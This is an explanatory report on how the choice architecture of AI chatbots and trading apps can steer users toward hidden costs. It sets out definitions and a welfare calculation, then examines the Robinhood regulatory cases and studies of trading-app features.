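# How simplified AI interfaces shape user reliance and hidden costs

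## What does it mean for a simple interface to work against its user?

Most people meet artificial intelligence through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, a web page or app where they type into one box and get one answer a few seconds later. By then, the company has already decided which model (the trained program that writes the text) will reply, how long that model may work on the question, whether the conversation stays on file, and whether the company may train later models on it. Someone who wants a recipe or a letter to a landlord doesn't need to think about any of this, which is a large part of the appeal.

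The same arrangement lets the company influence people who aren't thinking about it. Regulators raised a similar concern about share-trading apps such as Robinhood, saying that their ease of use led customers into choices that earned the broker money at the customer's expense. Whether AI products do anything similar is an empirical question, but it is hard to ask clearly because people tend not to distinguish between "easy", "manipulative" and "harmful" in everyday speech.

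### The basic terms

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, including their order, number, wording and preset selection. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition and consumer protection regulator, uses the term neutrally. Its *Online Choice Architecture* (2022) gives examples such as which products a search lists first, how many steps it takes to cancel a subscription, and whether a box is already ticked. Every product has a choice architecture, good or bad, whether it is a booking site that lists forty hotels or a chatbot that names one.

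A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing, such as the preset model in a chatbot. According to OpenAI's October 2026 help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users who had left the model menu on "Latest" moved to GPT-6 when it reached their accounts, while those who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. People on the free and Go plans get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family. For them the preset is less of a default, since they cannot switch to Sol without changing plan.

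Data settings work the same way. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train its models on what individual users type into its coding assistant, Copilot, and on the assistant's responses, unless they opt out. The change applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans but not to business customers. GitHub says real-world data will make the suggestions more accurate and more secure for everyone.

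Friction is the time, effort or thought a product demands before an action is complete. Chatbots have very little friction when people use them. *Environmental Slow AI* (2026) points to ChatGPT's always-available text box and to Google's Gemini, whose suggestions appear in office software even when nobody asked for them. There may be much more friction when people try to leave. *Redesigning Trust* (2026), on financial interfaces, models a provider that wants to keep a customer who has decided to go. The provider can add steps to the cancellation process, show dialogs that encourage the customer to reconsider, and make the final button hard to see. Each addition is defensible on its own, and the customer remains formally free to leave. Economists call this kind of friction sludge.

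Designers also add friction for the user's benefit. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) collected 73 such designs from 24 recent papers. Most have the user contribute something, restrict access, or change the form of the output. For example, a homework assistant might show a solution only after the pupil has submitted an attempt.

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, and overreliance means acting on it when it is wrong. Both are behaviors, whereas trust is a state of mind. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses this distinction because a person who doubts a chatbot may still follow it to save time. The paper names frictionless interfaces as one possible cause of overreliance, because they can give users the impression that nobody needs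 to check. An obvious example is the interface that gives a single answer. Readers have to do some comparing when they get ten search results, but when they get one fluent paragraph, comparing sources is extra work that they have to think of doing.

A hidden cost is a loss of money, data, skill or the freedom to leave that the interface does not show when the user makes a choice. For example, a programmer can read and accept a Copilot suggestion without visiting the privacy page, which has the setting that lets GitHub train on the exchange. Loss of skill is even harder to show, because it builds up over months and no single answer causes it.

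### Dark patterns, and why the label settles little

Harry Brignull, a user interface designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks that get people to buy or sign up for things they did not mean to. In this report, it means an interface design that leads users into choices they would not make if informed and unhurried. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) reviewed the research and found related concerns but no consistent definition. *Dark commercial patterns* (OECD, 2022) proposes a working definition of dark patterns as business practices that use choice architecture to "subvert or impair consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice". It adds that such practices are likely to harm consumers, though the harm may be impossible to measure in many cases.

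Whether a pop-up that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, showed its users in 2025 worked against them depends on the definition. Anthropic had previously trained on conversations only if users switched that on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change to an opt-out model for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms. The pop-up had a large black "Accept" button and a much smaller switch for training, already on. The technology news site The Decoder, in *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*, called the design manipulative and said that it encouraged people to accept without thinking. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* describes the same window as giving users a choice, which they can change at any time. It also says that Anthropic keeps conversations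 for up to five years if users agree to training, and for 30 days if they refuse.

Both descriptions of the window are accurate. Under the definition used here, whether it works against its users depends on how many people left the switch on but would have turned it off if they had read the terms without rushing. A screenshot cannot show that number, but it can give good reason to measure it.

### Ease, steering and harm

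A product is easy to use when it has little friction. It steers users when its design or answers shift their choices towards options that pay the provider more. It harms users when they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. A product can have any one of these properties without the others.

Ease of use is usually just a benefit. The CMA's *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* (2022) notes that firms often use design to help customers, for instance by removing friction. Defaults also help, because they save people from configuring many settings before asking a question. Even critics of effortless AI mostly agree. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) argues that frictionless chatbots lead people to stop checking what they read, but it accepts that low effort makes sense for looking up minor facts and objects only when the stakes are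 high. Adding friction doesn't automatically protect people either. *Environmental Slow AI* cites a 2025 finding that people both turn down AI help that would have improved their work and accept help that makes it worse.

An interface can harm users without steering them. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine and the reader takes it, overreliance has led to harm, but the company earned nothing from the mistake. An interface can also steer users by being hard to use, as the cancellation maze shows.

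People tend to overlook that an interface can steer users without harming them. The CMA compares two defaults in computer security. Security settings that are switched on by default protect people who would never have found them. Automatic enrolment in a paid antivirus subscription works the same way, but some of those enrolled end up paying for something they neither want nor need. The subscription is still a good deal for a customer who needed it and would have forgotten to sign up, and the seller profits from that customer too. Steering harms users only when there is a conflict of interest, meaning that the best option for the user is not the one that pays the provider most.

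In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) call ease of use a noble goal, but suggest that it may also hide deception in chatbots, because the same friendly, effortless manner that helps people also misleads them. Their position paper reports no new measurements, but the observation seems right as far as it goes. Examining how a chatbot interacts with people will often fail to distinguish assistance from manipulation, which seems a reason to compare outcomes instead.

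### Counting the gain and the loss

Suppose a change of design moves a share *d* of a product's users from option A to option B. For the average user of the product, counting those who did not move:

Provider's gain = *d* × (margin on B − margin on A)

Users' loss = *d* × [(value of A − price of A) − (value of B − price of B)]

Margin is what the provider keeps after the cost of supplying the option, and value is what the option is worth in dollars to the people who moved. Steering requires the provider's gain to be positive, and harmful steering also requires the users' loss to be positive.

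In a hypothetical example, an AI company has 1,000 users and two plans, at $10 and $15 a month. When neither plan is preselected on the sign-up page, 20% of users choose the $15 plan. When the company preselects the $15 plan, 70% take it, so the design has moved 500 people (*d* = 0.5). Each pays $5 more a month, which brings the company an extra $2,500 a month, all of it profit if the two plans cost the same to run. If the $15 plan is worth $2 more a month to each person who moved, each is $3 a month worse off, and together they lose $1,500 a month.

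If the more expensive plan were worth $7 more to them, the same tick-box on the same screen would leave the 500 users $1,000 better off in total, while the company still collected its $2,500. The company's costs matter too, because computing power is expensive. If the more expensive plan cost $6 more per person to run, the company would lose $1 on each user it moved, and the design would be a mistake that hurt both sides.

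In the original case, with a $2 difference in value, the company's gain exceeds the users' loss by $1,000. An economist who adds up everyone's gains and losses would count the default as an improvement. A design can pass that test and still leave users worse off, so the formula keeps its two lines separate.

The measured effect depends on the page used as the starting point. The 20% came from a sign-up page with nothing ticked. Had the cheaper plan been ticked, the figure might have been lower and the measured effect of the change larger. Real disputes often depend on the choice of starting point. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, published in August 2026, originally described free users as restricted to a weaker model. OpenAI replied that the model, Luna, was better than the one free users had before. The writer accepted this but kept the main point, that free users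 had lost all access to the company's strongest reasoning models and that many do not realise how much the plans differ. OpenAI was comparing Luna with the earlier free model, while the writer was comparing it with the paid plans.

An average gain can also hide individual losses. Suppose the more expensive plan is worth $12 more a month to half of the 500 people who moved and nothing extra to the other half. They gain an average of $1 a month each, but 250 of them pay an extra $5 a month for nothing. In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make this point formally for nudges, which are small changes of presentation that leave every option open. A nudge's effect on welfare depends partly on whether it makes people's mistakes vary more or less from person to person. In their experiments, fuel-economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks reduced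 purchases of fuel-inefficient cars and sugary drinks, but Allcott and colleagues conclude that the labels may still have lowered welfare.

### What the evidence has to show

Evidence about a real product therefore has to show whether the design changed the user's choice, whether the provider gained, and whether the user lost.

Companies are well placed to answer the first two. They routinely run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of customers see different versions of a page, and they know their own margins. The OECD report describes a ticket reseller that found in 2015 that customers spent over 20% more when it hid compulsory fees until the end of the purchase, and went back to hiding them. Outsiders rarely have such data. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* shows a dialog that offers free users who want a better answer either an upgrade to the paid Plus plan or deeper reasoning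 from the free model. Whether the dialog steers users depends on how many buy Plus who would not have bought it if the dialog were worded differently.

It is hardest to establish whether the user lost, and researchers have often skipped this question. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, observe that people tend to call a nudge successful if it changes behaviour a great deal, and rarely ask whether anyone is better off. They measured the welfare effects of reports that compare a household's energy use with that of others. The reports raised welfare, but the usual method of evaluation overstated the gain by a factor of 3.7. Welfare is even harder to measure for AI products, because much of what users may give up has no price. For example, it is not obvious how to value five years of stored conversations, or what a programmer loses by no longer practising.

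Intent is a fourth question, and it matters more to law than to measurement, because the 500 people in the example lose $1,500 whether or not anyone at the company meant them to. Even in law its role has shrunk. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as quoted in *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023), covers practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", and California's privacy statute also refers to a design's substantial effect. One practical reason is that designers may bear no ill will and may not know that their pages contain dark patterns, as the OECD report notes. If a company tests many versions of a page and keeps whichever brings in the most money, it can end up with a harmful one that nobody set out to build.

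## What were trading apps accused of, and what did regulators establish?

Robinhood opened its share-trading app to the American public in March 2015. Its main selling point was that it charged no commission, while competing brokers charged about $5 per order. By June 2019, Robinhood had approved 9 million accounts.

Two regulators brought separate cases against Robinhood. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading in the United States, objected to the actual cost of the app's free trades and to what Robinhood told customers about it. The state of Massachusetts objected to the app's confetti, lists and notifications, among other things. The SEC put a figure on customers' losses, but Massachusetts never quantified what the app's features had cost anyone.

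### How a trade with no fee can cost money

When a customer taps "buy", the broker has to find somebody to sell the shares. Robinhood, like other brokers that serve the public, sent the order to a principal trading firm instead of a stock exchange. These firms handle huge numbers of such orders and hope to profit from them. The firm either sells the customer the shares itself or passes the order on to another market.

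Trading firms can pay for this business in two ways, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2020). They can pay the broker, which is called payment for order flow, or give the customer a better price than the best public quote, which is called price improvement. If the cheapest public offer for a share is $20.00 and the customer gets it for $19.99, the price improvement is one cent a share. Both come out of the trading firm's profit, so a broker that asks for more money for itself leaves less for its customers.

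Trading firms told Robinhood this when it negotiated with them in 2016. At least one added that the typical split for large brokers was 80% price improvement for customers and 20% payments to the broker. Robinhood agreed to roughly the reverse, explicitly offering to accept less price improvement for its customers in exchange for higher payments to itself.

Payment for order flow is legal in the United States if the broker discloses it in quarterly reports and does not let it interfere with best execution. Best execution is a broker's duty to seek the most favorable terms reasonably available for a customer's order. The broker doesn't have to check every order, but it must review the quality of its trades regularly and rigorously.

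Suppose a trading firm is prepared to give up 2 cents a share to win an order. Under the usual split the customer gets 1.6 cents of that and the broker 0.4 cents. Under Robinhood's split the customer gets 0.4 cents and the broker 1.6 cents. A Robinhood customer therefore pays 1.2 cents a share more than at a competing broker, but saves the $5 commission. Here is how that works out for three order sizes that appear in the SEC's findings:

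| Order | Cost of the worse price | Commission saved | Net result for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 shares | $1.20 | $5 | $3.80 better off |
| 500 shares | $6 | $5 | $1 worse off |
| 2,000 shares | $24 | $5 | $19 worse off |

On the largest order, Robinhood collects $32 from the trading firm. A conventional broker would collect $13 ($8 from the trading firm and $5 from the customer), so Robinhood gains the same $19 that the customer loses.

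The 2 cents are hypothetical, but the last row is close to what Robinhood found in a March 2019 analysis of its own trades. Orders of more than 2,000 shares lost an average of over $23 each in price improvement compared with competitors, and $23 is 1.15 cents a share on an order of 2,000. Orders of more than 500 shares lost an average of over $15. In the example, free trading stops saving the customer money at about 417 shares. Robinhood put the point much lower, concluding that on most orders of more than 100 shares customers would do better at another broker, even after paying that broker's commission.

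A customer could not have worked this out from the app, because it shows a commission of zero and does not show the price another broker would have obtained. Even a customer who checked the public quote might have found nothing wrong, because a price can be better than the quote and still worse than the one available elsewhere.

### What Robinhood told its customers

Before its launch, Robinhood said on its website that it expected to receive payment for order flow. In 2014, a best-selling book and several news articles made the practice controversial. That December, the company removed the reference from its page on how it made money and put up a separate page that called this revenue "indirect" and "negligible". It promised to update the main page if that changed.

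From 2015 to mid-2016, payment for order flow made up more than 80% of Robinhood's revenue. At some point in 2016 the company deleted the separate page, and until September 2018 the main page listed smaller sources of income, such as subscriptions, but left out the largest. When about 150 customers wrote in to ask how Robinhood made money, its staff did not tell them about the payments. In training documents from early 2018, Robinhood instructed staff to "avoid" the subject and described payment for order flow as an "incorrect" answer to the question.

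Robinhood disclosed the payments in the quarterly reports that the law requires, and its customer agreement said that the company "may" receive them. But the SEC alleged that Robinhood gave a different impression in the places where customers actually looked, including a page linked from its home page.

Robinhood added the payments to the list in the autumn of 2018, when journalists began asking about them. It also published a claim that its execution quality "matches or beats what's found at other major brokerages". The month it published the claim, its employees started comparing its trades with those of competitors and found that Robinhood did worse on most measures. A fuller analysis in March 2019 found that "no matter how we cut the data", Robinhood lagged far behind on the share of orders that received price improvement. Robinhood removed the claim from its website in June 2019, after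 SEC examiners had raised concerns.

Robinhood also had a committee to monitor execution. It met at least monthly from the autumn of 2016, but for two years it did not compare Robinhood's results with those of other brokers. In 2017 Robinhood built software that sent each order to the trading firm that had recently given the most price improvement on that stock. The software chose only among firms that had agreed to pay Robinhood's rates. When one firm said it would pay only a lower rate, Robinhood stopped sending it orders.

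The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision, had already fined Robinhood $1.25 million in December 2019 for best execution failures in 2016 and 2017. FINRA found that Robinhood's reviews considered only the four firms that were paying it and left out hundreds of thousands of orders a month.

The SEC (2020) announced a settlement with Robinhood on 17 December 2020. Robinhood agreed to pay a $65 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC calculated that between October 2016 and June 2019 customers lost $34.1 million through inferior prices, even after accounting for the commissions they saved. The SEC's order gives this total for "certain" orders, so it doesn't measure the net result for all of Robinhood's customers, many of whom may have come out ahead. Dan Gallagher,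 the company's chief legal officer, said in InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $65 million to end SEC probe into stock orders* that the settlement concerned "historical practices that do not reflect Robinhood today".

This is the best-documented harm in the trading-app cases. There was a conflict of interest, a gain for Robinhood, a measured loss for customers, and internal evidence that senior staff knew about the gap by March 2019. But the SEC did not find that the app's layout had influenced anyone's choices. Customers lost money because Robinhood had negotiated a poor deal on their behalf and misdescribed it, which could also have happened at a broker that took orders by telephone.

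### The Massachusetts case

William Galvin, who regulates securities in Massachusetts as Secretary of the Commonwealth, filed a complaint against Robinhood in December 2020 that challenged the design of its app. It was the first action under a new state rule that imposes a fiduciary duty on brokers who advise ordinary customers, requiring them to put the customer's interests before their own. Galvin argued that a list headed "100 Most Popular" amounted to a recommendation. Robinhood answered that it was a "self-directed" broker and gave no advice.

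Robinhood also sued to have the rule struck down. A lower court agreed in March 2022 that Galvin had exceeded his powers, but the state's highest court reversed that decision on 25 August 2023. Wendlandt (2023) wrote for the court in *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth* that state law allowed Galvin to make the rule and that the SEC's own standard of conduct for brokers did not override it. The court decided only these legal questions, not the disputed factual question of whether Robinhood's lists amounted to advice.

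According to the opinion, a broker that depends on payment for order flow earns more when its customers trade more, and arguably has a reason to favor the trading firm with the best rebate over the one with the best price. Wendlandt also recorded Robinhood's position that its business model opened the market to more people and pushed other brokers to abolish their commissions.

Robinhood settled in January 2024 instead of appealing to the US Supreme Court (Hilton, 2024, *Robinhood agrees to $7.5M penalty to settle 'gamification' charges*). The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024) sets out the terms. The Division, part of Galvin's office, described Robinhood's customers as young and inexperienced. For parts of the period it examined, which began in December 2017, the median customer was about 31 and had about $240 in the account, and about half of all customers were first-time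 investors.

Customers with small accounts probably did not lose most of the $34.1 million. Someone with $240 cannot buy 500 shares of most companies, and a $5 commission would have cost them about 2% of their savings on every order, so free trading probably saved them money per trade. Any harm the app did them would have had to come from trading too often or choosing investments badly, which was the subject of the Massachusetts complaint.

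The Division listed Robinhood's digital engagement practices, the regulators' term for notifications, lists, rewards and other prompts to act. The home screen showed new customers a list of stocks chosen for their popularity with other Robinhood users. Some customers who had just deposited money received a notification that began "Choosing stocks is hard" and led to "Top Movers", a list of the stocks whose prices were changing the most. Another notification read "Can't decide which stocks to buy?" and led to the "100 Most Popular".

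Robinhood showed digital confetti on the screen after a customer's first trade. New customers received a free share, which they revealed by rubbing the screen like a lottery ticket. Robinhood advertised shares in companies such as Apple, Visa and Microsoft, although the chance of getting one was low. People waiting for early access to a cash management product could move up the queue by tapping a picture of a debit card, up to 1,000 times a day. A message invited those who reached the limit to come back the next day if they were "feeling tappy".

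By the time of the settlement Robinhood had already dropped most of this. The changes ordered apply only to customers in Massachusetts:

| Feature | What Robinhood had already done | What the Division ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Lists based on Robinhood data, such as "100 Most Popular" | No withdrawal recorded | Add a notice that the list reflects Robinhood data and is not directly related to the overall market |
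| Emojis | No withdrawal recorded | Remove them from every stage of a transaction |
| Tapping to move up a waitlist | Stopped after the complaint | Never use a similar feature again |
| Confetti | Stopped by 31 March 2021 | Never again use confetti, or other celebratory images tied directly to how often people trade |
| Notifications promoting "Top Movers" and "100 Most Popular" | Stopped by January 2022 | Never again send general notifications that highlight particular lists |
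| Scratch-off free shares | Stopped by 5 April 2021 | Never again use features that mimic games of chance |

Robinhood also had to hire an independent consultant to confirm the changes and to review how it used lists and prompts with inexperienced customers. The Division did not order specific changes to two other features on its list: alerts about price changes in stocks a customer already owned, and the reward of up to $500 a year in free stock for recruiting friends. The design changes also did not affect payment for order flow, so Robinhood still earned more when people traded more.

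### What the Massachusetts order established

The Division reported that more than 200 customers who had declared no investment experience averaged at least five trades a day. At least 25 of them made at least 15 trades a day, and those 25 made 125,790 trades in total, or about 5,000 each. At least 10 averaged 25 trades a day while they were active, and some averaged between 58 and 92.

These figures show that inexperienced people could trade at an extreme rate on Robinhood without the company stopping them, which is a failure of supervision, but they don't show that the app's features caused the trading. Robinhood had about 487,000 accounts in Massachusetts alone, so 200 people are at most one in 2,400 of its customers. A few compulsive traders might turn up at any broker that charges nothing per trade. The Division did not report how often similar beginners traded at other brokers, or whether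 these 200 traded less after the confetti and notifications were gone. Researchers have tested the features' effects separately, with experiments and trading records.

In its order, the Division stated that Robinhood had built features such as confetti and popularity lists without procedures "reasonably designed to supervise" them in the way needed to protect customers. It did not state that the features were unlawful in themselves. The same findings also cover two matters that have little to do with these features: outages that locked customers out of their accounts in March 2020, and careless approval of customers for options, which are riskier contracts on the future price of a share.

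The Division concluded that these findings, taken together, showed two violations of state law. The first was a failure to supervise, which also covered a 2021 data breach, and the second was "unethical or dishonest conduct or practices" under a regulation that requires brokers to observe high standards of commercial honor. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the violations or the facts about its app. It admitted only the facts about the breach, in which an intruder obtained contact details for about 117,000 people in Massachusetts. The $7.5 million fine covers both the app and the breach, so it doesn't show how much Robinhood was fined for the design features alone.

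In *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges* (InvestmentNews, 2024), a Robinhood spokesperson said the company did not accept that its app was or ever had been "gamified". The spokesperson said that the settlement was about supervisory controls, and that the order did not find that the features themselves broke the regulations or the fiduciary rule, or that they had a bad influence on customers' behavior.

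Most of this is accurate. The word "gamified" does not appear in the order, the listed violations do not include a breach of the fiduciary rule, and the Division did not find that the features changed what customers did. Robinhood is less accurate if it means that the order faults only its supervision. The Division also found unethical conduct, including conduct described in the section on the app's features, but didn't specify how much of the blame belonged to the features rather than the outages or the options approvals. Galvin's office nonetheless described the outcome as a settlement over gamification, as did headlines such as *Robinhood Pays $7.5M To Settle Massachusetts "Gamification" Charge*. The case ended before anyone had to prove that charge.

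### FINRA's penalties

Robinhood's options approvals are in some ways a clearer example of harmful ease than its confetti. Brokers must ask about a customer's experience and appetite for risk before allowing options trading, and this friction is meant to protect the customer. Robinhood left the decision largely to software. The Massachusetts Securities Division found that Robinhood had approved people under 21 who claimed more than three years' experience trading options, and people it had rejected a few minutes earlier. During part of the period, Robinhood approved about 71,700 Massachusetts residents for options trading, about two-thirds of whom had reported little or no investment experience.

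In June 2021 FINRA had reached similar conclusions nationwide. It found that Robinhood's "option account approval bots" had approved thousands of customers for options trading who did not meet the firm's own criteria or whose applications should have raised suspicion. FINRA fined the company $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million to customers, the largest financial penalty in FINRA's history at the time.

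More than $7 million of the compensation was for customers who had lost money because of false or misleading information. For example, Robinhood had misinformed customers about how much cash they had and whether they could trade with borrowed money. One customer, who died by suicide in June 2020, had turned borrowing off and left a note expressing confusion about how he could have used it. Robinhood had also shown him an inaccurate negative balance. Nobody suggested that the company profited from displaying wrong balances, so this report treats the case as harm without steering. It may be the most serious issue in any of these cases.

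FINRA acted again in 2025, fining two Robinhood companies $26 million and ordering $3.75 million in compensation. Most of its findings concerned internal matters, such as weak controls on money laundering, but one was about a default that customers did not properly understand. Robinhood converted market orders, which are instructions to trade at whatever price is available, into orders with a price limit. Such a limit can protect a customer from a sudden jump in price, but Robinhood had described the practice inaccurately or incompletely, and some customers whose orders it cancelled tried again and got a worse price. FINRA also found that Robinhood had not properly supervised the social media influencers it paid, some of whom had made misleading posts. As in 2021, the company neither admitted nor denied the charges.

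### From banning features to banning conflicts

A list like the one in Massachusetts is weak because a company can always think of something that isn't on it. In July 2023, the SEC tried a more general approach, proposing a rule on "predictive data analytics", meaning software that predicts or directs how investors behave. Under the proposal, a firm would have had to determine whether its use of such technology with investors placed its own interests ahead of theirs and, if so, remove the conflict or neutralize its effect (SEC, 2023).

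Existing federal rules on brokers' conflicts of interest apply mainly when a broker makes a recommendation, which is why Robinhood's claim to be "self-directed" matters so much. The SEC's proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), would also have covered an app's design and messages where these "nudge or prompt more immediate and less informed action", whether or not the firm intended that result. One of the SEC's examples was software that drifts towards recommending whatever is most profitable for the firm, then sends its suggestions to many customers through a chatbot or phone notifications.

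Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, opposed the proposal because, she said, it gave up on disclosure as a cure for conflicts. She argued that existing rules already required brokers and advisers to deal with conflicts. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, replied in InvestmentNews' *SEC proposal would require brokers, advisors to remediate conflicts* that the real issue was whether the software was optimizing partly for the broker. Robinhood's history partly supports Gensler, since the company disclosed its order-flow payments in the required reports, yet customers who asked still didn't learn about them. It also partly supports Peirce, because the SEC penalized that conduct without a new rule.

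In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. The SEC stated in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) that it does not intend to issue final rules on them and would start any future action with a new proposal.

The European Union instead banned payment for order flow from March 2024, though a temporary exemption delayed the ban in Germany until 1 July 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin outlines key dos and don'ts for neobrokers after the PFOF ban* (2026), the German regulator BaFin has told brokers not to accept payments or any other benefit for choosing where to send an order, and not to design ways around the ban. PayTechLaw's *The PFOF ban comes into force* describes one of BaFin's examples of a forbidden workaround, in which a trading venue owned by the broker's corporate group charges an unusually high fee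 and the profit flows back to the broker.

Banning one payment can leave the conflict of interest behind it in place, as brokers' response to the ban shows. Trade Republic, a German app with more than 10 million customers, has said that order-flow payments made up less than 30% of its revenue. *Trade Republic Rebuilds Trade Execution as EU Payment-for-Order-Flow Ban Takes Hold* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company introduced a system that compares prices across exchanges and charges customers a €1 settlement fee. A visible fee is easier to compare than a hidden fraction of a cent. But Trade Republic also fills the orders itself, taking the other side of its customers' trades, so it can still gain from giving them a worse price. Its promise to match the best available quote protects customers only if someone checks that it does so.

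Whether the ban helps customers is disputed. City AM's *Banning payment for order flow is an EU blunder*, an opinion piece, argues that trading firms compete for these orders and so often offer slightly better prices than the exchanges. The SEC's findings partly support this, since most American retail brokers get price improvement on the vast majority of the orders they send to trading firms. The 20 to 80 split is what hurt Robinhood's customers, and a regulator could in principle have restricted the split without banning the payments. Britain banned the payments more than a decade ago, and its regulator is now reviewing that ban.

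### Prediction markets

The latest dispute concerns event contracts, a different product in the Robinhood app that pays out if a specified event happens, such as a team winning a match. Bomey (2026) reported in *Robinhood expands prediction markets despite legal uncertainty* that the company was expanding this business in September 2026 despite doubts about its legal future. The federal derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), counted about $6 billion of trading in sports contracts in December 2025, across 1.55 million customer accounts.

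Critics, including the plaintiffs in a California lawsuit, say Robinhood disguises gambling as investment by presenting event contracts as a "modern, sophisticated form of investing", according to Law360's *Robinhood Accused Of Tricking Users Into Illegal Betting*. No court has ruled on the claim. Several states treat the contracts as unlicensed betting. In October 2026, Robinhood agreed to stop offering new sports contracts in Ohio while the courts decide whether they are legal, according to Law360's *Robinhood Agrees To Pause Sports Event Contracts In Ohio*. A month later, it sued to prevent similar action in Missouri.

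On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule that replaces the threat of a blanket ban on such contracts with a case-by-case test of the public interest. The day before, it had proposed limits on how companies sell them to the public. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) lists proposed restrictions on "risk-free" trading bonuses, undisclosed promotion by influencers, funding by credit card, and displaying odds the way a bookmaker does. The restriction on displaying odds would regulate what customers see on the screen, much like the Massachusetts ban on scratch-off tickets, but it would apply nationwide and to every firm covered. Because it is still only a proposal, Robinhood can keep displaying odds as it likes unless another rule stops it.

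## Did the design of trading apps change how people traded?

An app that attracts beginners will have customers who trade badly even if its design has no effect on them. Many of Robinhood's customers were first-time investors, who are more likely than others to buy whatever catches their eye. So even if people on a lively app trade more often, or lose more, than people on a dull one, the design may not be the cause. Researchers also need to know how the same people would have traded with a different screen, which is hard to find out.

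*Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of real customers, analyzed the records of 176,159 people who used several popular British trading apps. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, published the study, which covers seven months between November 2021 and November 2022. It groups the apps by how many digital engagement practices they used. The median customer of the apps with five or more made seven times as many trades as the median customer of the apps with one or none. Losses of more than 2% of income were also 4.8 percentage points more common on the apps with the most practices, after adjusting for differences such as age and gender.

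But the apps also sold different products. Only those with the most features offered cryptocurrencies and contracts for difference (short-term bets on a price), and these two products accounted for virtually all of the worse returns. Someone who wants to bet on Bitcoin will choose an app that sells it, regardless of its notifications. The features may have pushed some customers into these products, but the records can't show whether they did, and Gathergood and colleagues warn against reading their results as cause and effect. They had asked the companies for their own tests of how the features affected customers, but as of the end of 2022 no company had run one.

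### Testing one list

*Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gets around this problem for one feature of Robinhood's app. It uses counts of how many Robinhood users held each stock from May 2018 to August 2020, when Robinhood stopped publishing them. A website called Robintrack saved the counts about once an hour. They don't identify people or individual trades, but a jump in a stock's count shows that many customers bought it at about the same time.

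Robinhood's customers concentrated their buying in the same stocks more than other individual investors did. On an average day, ten stocks accounted for 35% of their net buying, compared with 24% for retail investors in general (members of the public trading for themselves).

On 2 March 2020, when Robinhood's app was down for almost the whole trading day, retail investors' share of all trading fell by about 6% relative to its usual level. In the 50 stocks that Barber and colleagues judged most likely to be attracting attention, it fell by 28%. Robinhood's customers evidently did much of the retail trading in those stocks. This could be because the app directed their attention there, or because it attracted people who already liked exciting stocks.

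To separate these explanations, the study uses "Top Movers", the list of 20 stocks that Robinhood promoted in some of the notifications Massachusetts objected to. Robinhood ranked the stocks by the size of the price change, regardless of direction, so a stock that had fallen 30% appeared above one that had risen 25%. Most financial websites list gainers and losers separately and tend to display the gainers more prominently. If the list influenced Robinhood's customers, they should have bought big losers about as eagerly as big gainers, while other retail investors should have preferred the gainers.

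For price changes of the same rank, retail investors in general bought far fewer losers than gainers, while Robinhood's customers bought slightly more losers than gainers. The app's design may explain the difference, but Barber and colleagues acknowledge that Robinhood may just have had more customers who like to buy after a fall.

Their best test uses an obscure Robinhood rule that limited the list to companies whose shares were worth more than $300 million in total. The researchers compared stocks worth $300 million to $350 million whose prices had moved enough to make the list with stocks worth $250 million to $300 million that had moved by similar amounts but were too small to appear.

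A company worth $305 million is much like one worth $295 million, and the same Robinhood customers could buy either on the same day. If those customers were unusually inexperienced, or unusually fond of stocks that had crashed, that would affect both companies equally. The main thing that changes abruptly at $300 million is whether a stock can appear on the list, so the list probably caused any sudden jump in buying at that point.

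In the simplest version of the test, a stock just above the cutoff for the list gained about 96 more holders during the day than one just below it. That is a large difference, since the median stock on Robinhood had only 160 holders. The researchers also tried a false cutoff at $250 million, where neither group of stocks could appear on the list, and found no significant difference in holders gained.

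The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The researchers ran the test in 12 ways, varying the range of company sizes and the shape of the fitted curve, and estimated between 49 and 247 extra holders. All 12 estimates are positive, and nine are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A possible weakness is that $300 million is also a conventional upper limit for "micro-cap" companies, so other websites and stock-picking tools may use the same cutoff. The test with a false cutoff at $250 million doesn't rule that out. Still, the comparison of gainers and losers points the same way, and it's unlikely that both results had nothing to do with the list. Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022) state outright in the version published a year later in the *Journal of Finance* that the app's features partly drove the behavior.

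The test does not show whether the extra buyers would otherwise have bought a different stock or nothing. Robinhood earned money on orders for any stock, so a list that only moved customers from one stock to another would not count as steering.

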